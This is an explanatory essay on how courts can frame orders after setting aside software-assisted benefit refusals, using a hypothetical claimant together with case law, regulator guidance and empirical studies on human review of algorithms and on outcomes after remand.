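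A direction to use the full record stops the official from relying on a summary and saves the applicant from sending everything again. But the full record also contains the first refusal and the software's output, and an official who reads those may start from the wrong answer. A judge can exclude the suspect material, which is sensible when it is worthless but riskier when it might be right. For example, Ms Tolley could conceivably own a car.

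New evidence can help either side. Armatowicz needed the chance to prove that the CRA had blocked his applications, while Yansane's officer used the new decision to question him and found reasons to disbelieve him. An applicant whose papers are already complete may do better to ask the judge to limit the new decision to the point the agency got wrong. Ms Tolley can't expect that, because nobody has yet assessed her household income. She can ask for a warning before any refusal, as the Abu Dhabi office already gives. Its officers may approve a returned application on the existing papers, but must write to the applicant first if they are leaning towards refusal.

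### Reasons, deadlines and money in the meantime

A direction to give specific reasons is useful if the first reasons were empty, though a judge may see no need for one because agencies often have a general duty to give reasons. In Armatowicz's case, such a direction could have required the CRA to say which invoices it rejected and why. However, an official may address only the points the judge lists and ignore everything else. The Abu Dhabi office bans template refusals on returned files, but this is one office's internal rule, and an applicant might not be able to enforce it.

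A deadline lets the applicant tell whether the new decision is late, while wording such as "as expeditiously as possible" is too vague for that. *IRCC officer failed to come to grips with Iranian girl's application* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a similarly vague order, in which a judge told IRCC to reconsider on an "expedited basis" a 17-year-old Iranian musician's application to attend a Canadian high school. A deadline also guards against the case being forgotten. Meurrens Law reports that news of a court's ruling sometimes fails to reach the visa office, and that in 2022 IRCC's litigation branch stopped monitoring most returned cases.

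The main objection to setting a deadline for one applicant is that it pushes others back. Brazil has had this problem on a large scale. Claimants in the federal court region that includes São Paulo were bringing about a thousand cases a month against the national social security institute, the INSS, according to the Centro Local de Inteligência de São Paulo's *Nota Técnica nº 9164268/2022* (2022). Many only wanted a decision on an overdue claim. In a settlement that took effect in June 2021, the INSS accepted maximum processing times for everyone, partly to discourage these "queue-jumping" lawsuits. If it misses a deadline, an emergency unit has ten days to decide the claim.

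General time limits are fairer if the agency meets them. But an applicant with a court order has already waited in the queue and received an unlawful decision, so a short individual deadline seems justified.

The applicant may also need money before the new decision. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that in October 2016 a federal judge barred Arkansas from reducing the benefits of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, until the state could explain the cut. She died the following week, so back pay would have been of little use to her.

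When an agency has cut an existing benefit, the judge can restore the previous amount. A new claimant has no previous amount to restore, so ordering the agency to pay her resembles a provisional award. If she turns out to be ineligible, either the public loses the money or she owes it back.

### Arkansas bans a formula

The hardest direction to write is the one on whether the agency may use the disputed software again. The error may recur if the judge allows it, but a ban may leave the agency without another lawful way to decide. A long dispute in Arkansas involved both problems.

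For about 17 years, state nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person would get under Medicaid, the public health programme for Americans on low incomes. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm that used answers from a 286-question assessment to place people in one of 23 tiers, each with a set number of weekly hours. Nurses could no longer move anyone to another tier. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food and had to stay in soiled clothing.

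Jones and six others sued in January 2017. Within two weeks, Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing them under the algorithm and reducing their hours. The plaintiffs had also asked him to restore their hours to the level at the end of 2015. The Arkansas Supreme Court, which upheld the order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), described it as covering only reassessments and reductions.

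In May 2018 Griffen extended the ban to everyone in the programme. He barred the department from using the algorithm until it had "properly promulgated" a rule authorising it, because the department's public notice had not explained the change. He did not find that the algorithm gave people too few hours.

The department soon brought back the same algorithm under an emergency rule, which requires no public notice. Its spokeswoman, Amy Webb, said an ordinary rule would have taken months and the department would not make thousands of people wait, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, said the department had manufactured the emergency to keep the public out. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt.

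In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority considered the emergency rule properly promulgated, so the department had not breached the "express terms" of the order, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Chief Justice Dan Kemp, dissenting, thought the department had circumvented the order. He may well have been right about its motives, but Griffen had banned the algorithm only until the department followed a procedure, so it could comply without changing anyone's hours.

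The ban also left it unclear how the state could allocate care hours. De Liban argued that nurses could go back to using their own judgment, but a federal Medicaid official told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. A court that orders human decisions should therefore check that the law lets a human make them.

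Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018, after the department held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 enrolled people were overdue for their annual assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department moved to a different method three months later. The ban may have protected people already in the programme from further cuts, but it did not help new applicants, who had no earlier hours to keep.

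### Idaho restores the money

A federal judge in Idaho took nearly the opposite approach, restoring people's benefits while leaving the software in use. Idaho sets a yearly Medicaid budget for each adult with a developmental disability who lives outside an institution. An assessor records the person's needs, and the software adjusts a fixed starting figure up or down. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. When the state reduced budgets in 2011, its letters did not explain why.

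In March 2012, Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho issued an injunction in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012) that both sides had agreed to. The state had to restore the services in the plaintiffs' support plans from before July 2011. It could not use the new budgets to cut those services again until it had sent a court-approved notice and offered a fair hearing. It also had to let participants copy the program's spreadsheets and their own case files. Either side could ask the judge to clarify what the order covered.

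Winmill later extended the injunction to all of the programme's participants, who numbered about 3,600. In *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represented them, put the restored assistance at about $30 million a year.

He ruled on the budget tool itself in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The state had started with 3,512 participants' records but could use only 733 of them to build it. State staff estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of participants too little, and nobody had checked how many. When officials still reconsidered budgets by hand, they had raised 62% of them. (That figure presumably covers only budgets that participants had questioned, so it overstates the error rate for everyone.)

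Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in breach of the Constitution. He did not ban the tool. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, and he thought an agreed solution would be far better than one he imposed. He gave the state 90 days to produce four plans: to let participants use the assessment booklet in appeals, to find each participant a suitable representative, to define the "health and safety" standard for a larger budget, and to improve the tool and test it regularly.

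The parties then settled, and the state promised a new tool. Until it is ready, each participant's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The state missed the court's June 2022 deadline. It had chosen a replacement assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. When Winmill ruled that some of them must have access, the publisher stopped working with Idaho.

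In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt, mainly because it had delayed the new tool without asking him. The department argued that it could not be in contempt because no court order contained the settlement. Winmill found that he had approved the settlement in 2017 but neglected to sign the order incorporating it, and he corrected the oversight retroactively. An applicant who settles should make sure that the judge has signed an order incorporating the terms.

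The sanction was mild, requiring the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. After 13 years on the case, Winmill wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements meant to reform whole departments. By January 2026 the state was "back to square one" in its search for a tool, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

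Idaho's participants have thus lived for years with a tool that a judge found unconstitutional. But the restored budgets protected many of them from its worst effects, and that protection matters more to people who depend on daily care than which tool the state uses. It is weaker for people who joined later, because the tool may have produced all their budgets.

### An order for Ms Tolley

A short order could deal with most of these points for Ms Tolley. The time periods in it are examples, and courts in some countries may not have the power to order everything in it.

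1. *The court sets aside the refusal, and the agency shall decide the claim again.* Setting the refusal aside would not by itself oblige the agency to decide her claim.
2. *An official who took no part in the refusal shall make the new decision. The agency shall not issue a decision that software has made.* This prevents the agency from treating an updated program as a different decision-maker.
3. *The official shall consider the claim form and everything Ms Tolley has sent, and shall disregard the vehicle match and any total based on it. The official may count a vehicle only if evidence beyond a matching name and date of birth shows that she owns it.* The clause bans the faulty inference but leaves the agency free to use the register and the rest of its software, so it should not cause a backlog like the one in Arkansas. If she really owns a car, the agency can still prove it.
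4. *Within 7 days the agency shall send her the material that the official will consider, including any data from software. She may add evidence and comments within 14 days after that.* She never had a chance to answer the first match, and she can't correct data that she hasn't seen.
5. *Before refusing the claim on any ground, the official shall tell her the ground and allow her 10 days to answer.* Her brother's wages are the likeliest new ground. The clause lets the agency examine them but not surprise her with them.
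6. *The official shall give written reasons listing each asset and each item of income counted, with its amount and source.* The first letter gave only a total, which hid the car.
7. *The agency shall decide within 42 days of this order.* That leaves enough time for the steps above, and anyone can tell whether the agency has complied.
8. *If the agency misses that date, it shall pay her the benefit at the ordinary rate until it decides, and shall not recover those payments if the claim fails.* Immediate payment would be hard to justify while nobody knows whether she qualifies. Payment after the deadline puts the cost of delay on the agency, and she can spend the money without fear of a debt. If the agency had stopped an existing benefit, the order should instead restore the payments at once.
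9. *Either side may return to this court about the meaning of the order or compliance with it.* The Idaho injunction had a similar clause. Without one, she might have to start a new case to enforce the result of the old one.

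## Checking that a person really decided the second time

Suppose the agency appears to comply with Ms Tolley's order. Within six weeks, an official she has not dealt with before sends her a second refusal, which says the agency has fully reviewed her claim. The official may have spent an hour on her bank statements and her brother's payslips, or may have opened the file, seen the old total of $11,500 and clicked "confirm".

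Data protection regulators have worked out tests for whether a person was really involved in a decision, because the special European and British rules on automated decisions depend on this. They did not write the tests for court-ordered redeterminations, and a Canadian or American judge need not follow them. But an applicant anywhere can use them to explain to a judge what a second decision lacks.

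### What the reviewer needs

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published updated draft guidance in March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), a person's involvement counts as meaningful if that person

- reviews the decision early enough to affect it;
- can influence the outcome;
- has discretion and authority to change it;
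- has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria in every case. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because unchecked decisions would still have no human involvement.

The ICO calls a review that someone requests after an automated decision human "intervention", as distinct from human "involvement". A redetermination more closely resembles intervention. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the agency should give the reviewer the original facts that the system used, require the reviewer to consider any new evidence from the applicant, and keep a record of how the person reviewed the decision. Ms Tolley's official would therefore need the register entry itself, including any address or licence number it contains, because an official with only the $11,500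 total could check the addition but couldn't verify the details about the car.

Officials may have formal authority to change a decision but little freedom to use it in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wants reviewers to be able to override a system without fear of repercussions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025). The Arkansas nurses lost even their formal authority. A tired official will also tend to accept the software's answer if departing from it requires a written justification and accepting it does not.

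The reviewer also has to know the subject. Training on the software would teach Ms Tolley's official to distrust a match on name and birthday, but deciding whether her brother's wages count takes knowledge of benefits law. The program never processed those wages. Dutch guidance from July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

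The ICO's list does not mention time or reasons, but a reviewer can hardly meet its requirements without enough time. Reasons are important because the applicant can't watch the official at work, so a letter that answers her arguments is often her only evidence that anyone read them.

The EDPS accepts lighter checks for low-risk decisions in its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), but expects more formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk to people is high. A decision that takes away someone's rent money should count as high risk. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they apply meaningful human involvement.

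### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

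If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender generally could not have given her a full one because it would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the banks relied heavily on the score, it played "a determining role". The EU judges were concerned that companies could otherwise avoid the rules by treating the score as mere preparation.

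Under the ruling, an applicant can point to how officials usually decide, even if an official signed the decision. If officials refuse nearly everyone for whom the program finds a car, Ms Tolley could argue that the match determines the outcome and the officials only announce it. But the court didn't set a percentage that would be enough. If the software were nearly always right, careful officials would also agree with it nearly every time, so a high rate of agreement is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that officials are leaving the decision to the software.

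The case also involved a separate company that produced the score, so an agency that runs its own software could argue that the ruling does not apply to it. Even where a separate company is involved, German courts have differed on how much an applicant must prove. In April 2025 a trial court in Bavaria presumed that a business that pays for a score relies on it heavily, unless proven otherwise (LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025)). Two months later a Bavarian appeal court required more than a possibility that the score influenced the decision (OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025)). The presumption seems fairer to applicants, who cannot see how the decision-maker used the score. A judge could reason similarly that an agency buys software because it expects its officials to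 use it.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision must consider how far it relied on profiling (using software to evaluate things like a person's finances, health or behaviour). The Act applies the same test to some second decisions. If a law enforcement body withholds the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, it must reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker because it requires only that the process include "an opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision. An official who clicks "confirm" without reading would probably pass this weaker test, but should fail the test for meaningful involvement.

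An agency might answer that its software made no decision. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and has a machine reject the rest. A person made that decision in advance, and the machine only applies it. Ms Tolley's agency could describe its $10,000 limit in the same way. She could reply that the program did more than apply the limit, because it also inferred from a name and a birthday that she owned a car. The agency would then point out that a person wrote the matching rule too. Her position seems stronger, but the ICO's draft does not settle the matter.

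### Austria's jobseekers

An Austrian ruling gives a better idea of what a court may accept as real involvement. The country's public employment service developed a program called AMAS, which used data such as age, gender, education and health to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into high, medium and low groups. People in the low group could still get most kinds of support but not expensive specialised training.

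The data protection authority banned the program in 2020. After several appeals, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on September 1, 2025 that it did not make prohibited automated decisions, because advisers kept full authority over the assessment, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the arrangements that persuaded the judges:

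- Advisers interviewed every jobseeker before assessing them.
- The service trained advisers to notice things the program left out, such as debts, housing problems and motivation.
- Advisers could see an explanation of each classification, and had to depart from it if they disagreed.
- The program could not overwrite an adviser's correction.
- Offices tracked corrections, so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the program's answer.
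- Advisers had to record any disagreement with the jobseeker, who could complain to an ombudsman.

The interview seems the most valuable of these for a redetermination, because the official talks to the person as well as seeing the score. A five-minute phone call to Ms Tolley might have settled the question about the car.

But the court was judging arrangements that had not been fully tested. The program had been suspended since January 2021, and its planned compulsory use never began. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The judges found no indication that advisers would do so, given the instructions and controls. That reasoning relies heavily on instructions. A court reviewing a second decision can ask for records of what the official actually did, which are better evidence.

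The question will probably become more important in Britain. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's guide for London councils, explains that the restrictions relaxed by the 2025 Act had given public bodies a reason to involve a person before making a decision. For more applicants, the reviewer may now be the first person to look at their case.

### What happens when people check software

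Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. These policies called for people to oversee government algorithms but rarely cited evidence that this worked. Green concluded from the research available then that people could not reliably provide this oversight. He also thought the policies were harmful, because they made faulty software look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. He proposed instead that agencies publicly justify each algorithm before using it, with evidence that any human check is effective.

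Green was writing about officials who check outputs as the software produces them. Redetermination is easier in some ways, because the official knows that the first decision was unlawful, has the judge's reasons, and deals with an applicant who can point to the mistake. Green's criticism still applies in full if the agency shows the new official the same screen and asks whether it looks right.

Experiments have produced both discouraging and encouraging results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected but still fell from about 82% to about 46%.

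Dutch officials did not show the same deference to a machine. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave 1,345 civil servants an imagined case. The officials were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This does not show that they would catch a bad recommendation. The experiment also took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually wary of algorithms.

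The most encouraging evidence comes from real cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The workers had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, so they could notice when a score did not fit. This supports the regulators' insistence on access to the underlying evidence.

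### Deciding with or without the first answer

In all three studies, people could see the software's answer before they decided. An agency could also hide the first result from the new official. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives some idea of what would be lost. Researchers randomly chose which of almost 1,900 arrest cases would reach a judge with an algorithm's risk scores and bail recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the recommendation did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. The algorithm's recommendations alone generally did worse than the judge. Hiding them would therefore have done little harm to accuracy, at least with this tool in this court.

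A compromise is to have the official decide first and see the software's answer afterwards. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Some saw the AI's findings on an X-ray from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often and took no longer over the task, but they also resisted the AI when it was right. Having the official decide first therefore protects against the software's wrong answers, but some of its right answers will be rejected too.

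That loss depends on whether the person or the software is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them improved results when people alone outperformed the AI, but worsened results when the AI alone outperformed people.

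Once a court has rejected the car match, the software's answer on that point is of little use. Ms Tolley's official should therefore decide from the claim form, the bank statements and the payslips, and write down a provisional result before seeing the first refusal. The example order required the official to disregard the match, but people find it hard to disregard a figure they have already seen. It would be safer for a colleague to remove the match and the old total from the file first, and pass on the judge's ruling separately. None of these experiments involved officials remaking decisions that a court had set aside, so they support this procedure only by analogy.

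### Do people make fewer mistakes?

Human decisions may not be more accurate than automated ones, although applicants who ask for them usually assume they are. Folhapress reported that Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, examined refusals of pension and benefit claims by the social security institute, the INSS, and found that 13.2% of staff refusals in 2023 were wrongful, compared with 10.94% of automated refusals from January to May 2024.

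The two error rates are not directly comparable because they come from different periods and cover different claims. According to Folhapress, the INSS sends staff only the claims with complicated documents, and the TCU expected automation to leave officials with a growing share of hard cases. A staff error rate slightly above the software's could mean that staff are worse at the job, or that they are just as good but handle much harder claims.

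The software's error rate may also be understated. Besides the clear errors, the auditors found inconsistencies that could have led to a wrongful refusal in another 28.64% of the automated cases. If about one in twelve of those refusals was wrongful, the software's rate would match the staff's. Folhapress does not report a similar category for staff. It also does not give the number of files behind either percentage, so readers cannot tell whether chance explains the 2.3-point gap.

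The audit left out disability and welfare benefits. It also left out reviews and decisions made because of a court ruling, which matter most here. It compares first decisions by staff with first decisions by software, so it does not show how well staff do when they reconsider a refusal. Its error rates among refusals also do not show how often staff or software approved people who did not qualify. The INSS responded with a better figure from its own quality checks, saying that 91.8% of almost 30,000 cases assessed in a year kept the same final result. That figure seems to cover approvals as well as refusals, so the public cannot compare it directly with the TCU's.

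Two other audits are more useful because they describe the mistakes. The Comptroller General's office (CGU), the federal government's internal auditor, reported in its *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023) that automated refusals rose from 204,275 in 2021 to 869,558 in 2022, when there were 455,829 automated approvals. The software checked whether an applicant had attached a document in a particular slot but did not read it. It ignored documents that the applicant had put in the general slot or added after filing the claim.

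*Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), an audit by the INSS's own auditors, examined 261 automated refusals. In 110 of them (42%), the refusal rested on answers from the applicant that conflicted with the attached documents or the national register of work and contributions. Some of these applicants may not have qualified anyway, so the 42% is not an error rate, but anyone who opened the attachments could have seen the conflict and asked about it. The software refused 280,231 claims for the six kinds of benefit in the audit in the first half of 2025, so such a weakness can affect many people.

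A person with time to read can therefore correct a specific kind of error that this software could not. The INSS does not always give its staff that time. Their extra pay depends on productivity targets, and many told the TCU's auditors that management valued output far more than quality. In the auditors' survey, 73% agreed that their workload had made it harder to keep up with changes in the rules. Some took technical questions to a staff WhatsApp group because they got answers faster there than through official channels. When a court sends a refusal back to an office like this, the human decision may be no better than the automated one.

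### Reasons for wanting a person anyway

Suppose that software and officials made exactly the same number of mistakes. An applicant could still have good reasons to want an official.

One is the chance to be heard. Lamine Yansane lost again after his long interview, but he could at least answer questions and see what worried the officer. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. But a hearing is worth something only if it can change the result. An official who listens kindly to Ms Tolley but has no power to remove the car from the total isn't deciding her case.

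Discretion is another reason, though it matters more for some parts of a claim than others. It takes no judgment to see that $7,500 is less than $10,000, but whether a brother and sister who share a flat form one household may depend on who buys the food, how long he plans to stay and whether he would pay her rent if she couldn't. Green draws on scholars who argue that decisions involving ethics and context require human judgment, although one of them doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He also acknowledges the worry that discretion lets officials treat similar people differently. He describes algorithms as rigid rule-followers, which fits newer software less well, since a language model can read an unusual explanation and respond to it.

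Answerability depends less on how clever the software is than on who signs the decision. An official who signs a refusal can explain it to a judge, and the agency can retrain or discipline one who never reads the files. But Green's warning about blame applies here. If managers allow four minutes for each file and reward officials for agreeing with the program, it is unfair to hold the official alone responsible for a wrong answer. The official who signs should be answerable for reading the file, and the agency should be answerable for making that possible.

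### Signs of an empty review

In 2019 the ICO warned organisations that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains. The warning suggests where a court or an auditor should look. None of the signs below is conclusive, since each can have an innocent explanation.

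| Sign | Where to find it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes per file | System logs, or output divided by staff hours | The claim turned on one simple fact |
| Reviewers almost never change a result | Outcomes for each reviewer and type of case | The first decisions were nearly all correct |
| Wording copied from the first refusal or other people's letters | The letters themselves | A standard sentence on a standard point |
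| No mention of new evidence | The applicant's submissions and the second set of reasons | The evidence had no bearing on the ground of refusal |
| Nobody opened the attachments | Access logs | The official read a copy elsewhere |
| The decision predates the applicant's deadline for commenting | The dates on the file | She had already replied in full |

Time per file is easy to calculate from an agency's totals. If five officials working 40 hours each issue 1,200 second decisions in a week, they spend an average of at most ten minutes on each. That may be enough to confirm that a form lacks a signature, but not to read Ms Tolley's bank statements and payslips, consider her comments and write reasons. Logs are much better evidence than an estimate like the one that failed in Fatemah Mehrara's case.

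The reversal rate needs something to compare it with. The ICO advises organisations to monitor the results of human reviews, since frequent changes may indicate a faulty system. A very low rate is harder to interpret because it could result from excellent software or inattentive reviewers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports on a consultation in which the Dutch authority proposed distinguishing the two by counting how often reviewers reject the output and testing them with planted errors.

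An auditor can also have other staff decide a sample of cases again without seeing the software's answer. Suppose reviewers changed 3% of refusals in which the software had matched the applicant to a car. The auditor removes the match from 200 of these files and gives them to experienced officials, who would approve 60, or 30%. Unless most of those 60 applicants do own the car, the ordinary reviewers have been missing wrong matches.

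The auditor should count refusals and approvals separately. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment process in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. An average across both would make the manager look fairly careful. Benefit claims could follow the same pattern if officials read a file closely before approving a claim but hardly read it before refusing one.

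Copied wording is becoming a less useful sign that no official really considered a case. Canadian judges could spot the stock sentences in Farshid Safarian's refusal because other applicants had received the same ones. Generative AI can write each applicant a different, thoughtful-sounding letter that mentions the documents by name, even if no official has read those documents. If an agency uses such software to draft its second decisions, a judge should place less weight on fluent reasons and more on logs, notes and what the official can explain when questioned.

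Most applicants will never see those logs, so the sign they can use most easily is a second decision that doesn't mention their new evidence. Ms Tolley can prepare for this by sending a short numbered list with her comments. It would include a letter from the vehicle registry naming the car's real owner and a bank statement showing $7,500, and it would ask the official to respond to each item. If the second refusal repeats the $11,500 total and does not mention the registry's letter, she can show a judge both the refusal and the letter. She would not have to prove whether the official failed to read the letter or read it and ignored it.

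## How often the new decision favours the applicant

Ms Tolley's list of evidence will help her only if the second official is willing to change the result. Researchers who have followed cases after court have mostly found that the applicant does better the second time. Critics of judicial review often assume that agencies repeat the refusal with better paperwork. In Britain, this assumption shaped the rule that a court must refuse a remedy if the same outcome was "highly likely". The government wanted to prevent lawsuits that would change nothing (Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review*, 2015).

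### Thirty of 34 in England and Wales

Bondy, Platt and Sunkin collected all 502 judicial reviews that reached a final hearing in England and Wales between July 2010 and February 2012. They sent questionnaires to the claimants' solicitors in 407 of these cases and got 198 back. The claimant had won 100 of those 198 cases, and the court had invalidated a decision in 43 of the 100.

The public body had made a new decision in 34 of the 43 cases by the time the solicitor replied. Thirty of those decisions (88%) favoured the claimant, with outcomes such as a larger care budget, a police injury pension or release from prison after a new parole review. The other four repeated the original decision.

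This is the highest rate in any of the studies, but it rests on very few cases. If all nine outstanding decisions had gone against the claimants, the rate would have been 70%. The information also came from the winning side's lawyers, who may remember their successes better. The researchers checked some of it against published sources, but only about a quarter of the public bodies' solicitors returned their questionnaires. Immigration and asylum cases were the largest group, at 13 of the 43. Only three of the 198 claimants had gained or kept a state benefit, so the survey is weak evidence about claims like Ms Tolley's.

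The solicitors reported some gains even for the four claimants who got the same decision again. One, an asylum seeker, reportedly felt empowered by the case and set a helpful precedent, though these gains are of limited value to someone facing removal.

### Lower rates in Australia and Washington

In *Judicial review outcomes*, Creyke and McMillan (2004) studied what applicants in Australia ultimately obtained after winning judicial review. According to Bondy and colleagues, about 60% of applicants got a favourable outcome after the Federal Court set aside an agency's decision. Creyke and McMillan concluded that this disproved the belief that agencies routinely make the same decision again. The figure does disprove "routinely", but about 40% of successful applicants still did not get the result they wanted.

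Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, questioned the common assumption among administrative lawyers that a court's ruling controls what the agency then does in the case. They examined decisions that US federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies in 1984 and 1985, and found "major changes" in the challenger's favour in 40% of cases. Agencies completed almost two-thirds of the remands within a year, but one in ten was still pending almost five years later, according to a passage quoted by the legal scholar Daugirdas. Delays arose partly because agencies had closed the file on a regulation and moved the staff to other work before the court ruled, a problem less likely to arise with a single benefit claim.

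### American deportation cases

The most detailed evidence comes from US deportation cases. Walker and Saywell (2019), in *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, began with 239 cases from Walker's earlier study of the remand rule, all sent back by federal appeals courts. In 2013 they requested the agency's later decisions under the Freedom of Information Act. The government had blacked out so much that they had to use dates and facts to match decisions to court rulings, which they managed for 213 cases.

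The immigrant won at least some of the relief at issue in 108 of these cases (50.7%) and lost in 44 (20.7%). Nine of the 44 had failed to appear at their hearings. The other 61 cases were harder to classify. The immigration authorities had closed 34 of them, sometimes because the person had found another legal way to stay, left the country or died. Another 20 still had no final decision. The success rate is 51% if all 61 count as failures, and 71% if they are left out.

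The median time from the court's ruling to the agency's last decision was 579 days, and the longest was more than nine years. Some immigrants used the time to qualify for another status, so the delay did not always hurt them.

Lawyers represented 92.5% of the people in Walker and Saywell's sample. An earlier study they cite found that fewer than two in five people in American deportation proceedings had a lawyer. In the sample, people who won after remand were about as likely to have a lawyer as those who lost, so representation does not explain who won. But the results may not apply to someone who returns to the agency without a lawyer.

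### Social Security

Disability claims are closer to Ms Tolley's case, and the numbers are much larger. *Disability Programs* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined court decisions on Social Security disability claims from the 1995 to 2005 fiscal years. On average, federal district courts upheld 44% of the refusals, reversed 6% and sent 50% back to the agency. The report found that 66% of claimants received benefits after a remand. If every reversal also led to an award, about 39 of every 100 people whose cases the courts decided eventually got benefits, 33 of them through a new agency decision.

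Officials told the GAO that claimants' conditions may have changed or worsened during the long appeals. Some of the later awards may therefore have gone to people the agency had correctly refused at first.

The 66% figure is about two decades old. The Social Security Administration's *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed* counts 9,457 remands in the 2025 fiscal year but does not give their outcomes. If the old rate still held, about 6,200 of those claimants would get benefits. The same table counts 15,098 new lawsuits that year, but dividing remands by lawsuits would not give a success rate, because many of the remanded cases began in earlier years.

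An award may also cover only part of what the claimant asked for. NOSSCR's *October 2024 Forum Cases of Interest* (2024), a bulletin for claimants' lawyers, describes a Rhode Island case in which a court sent back Yasmin V.'s disability claim at the government's request. The official who reheard it awarded benefits only from the day after the previous refusal, and Yasmin V. went back to court. A simple count of awards would record this partial award as a success.

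Canada does not seem to publish a comparable figure for immigration decisions that its courts send back. Meurrens Law reports that IRCC no longer monitors most of those cases, and if so, IRCC may be unable to produce one.

### No separate figure for automated decisions

People made most of the decisions in these studies, and none of the studies reports automated decisions separately. The 7.5% approval rate in Telangana, India, comes from a court-ordered mass recheck of ration cards, so it is not comparable with rates for cases that individuals won in court.

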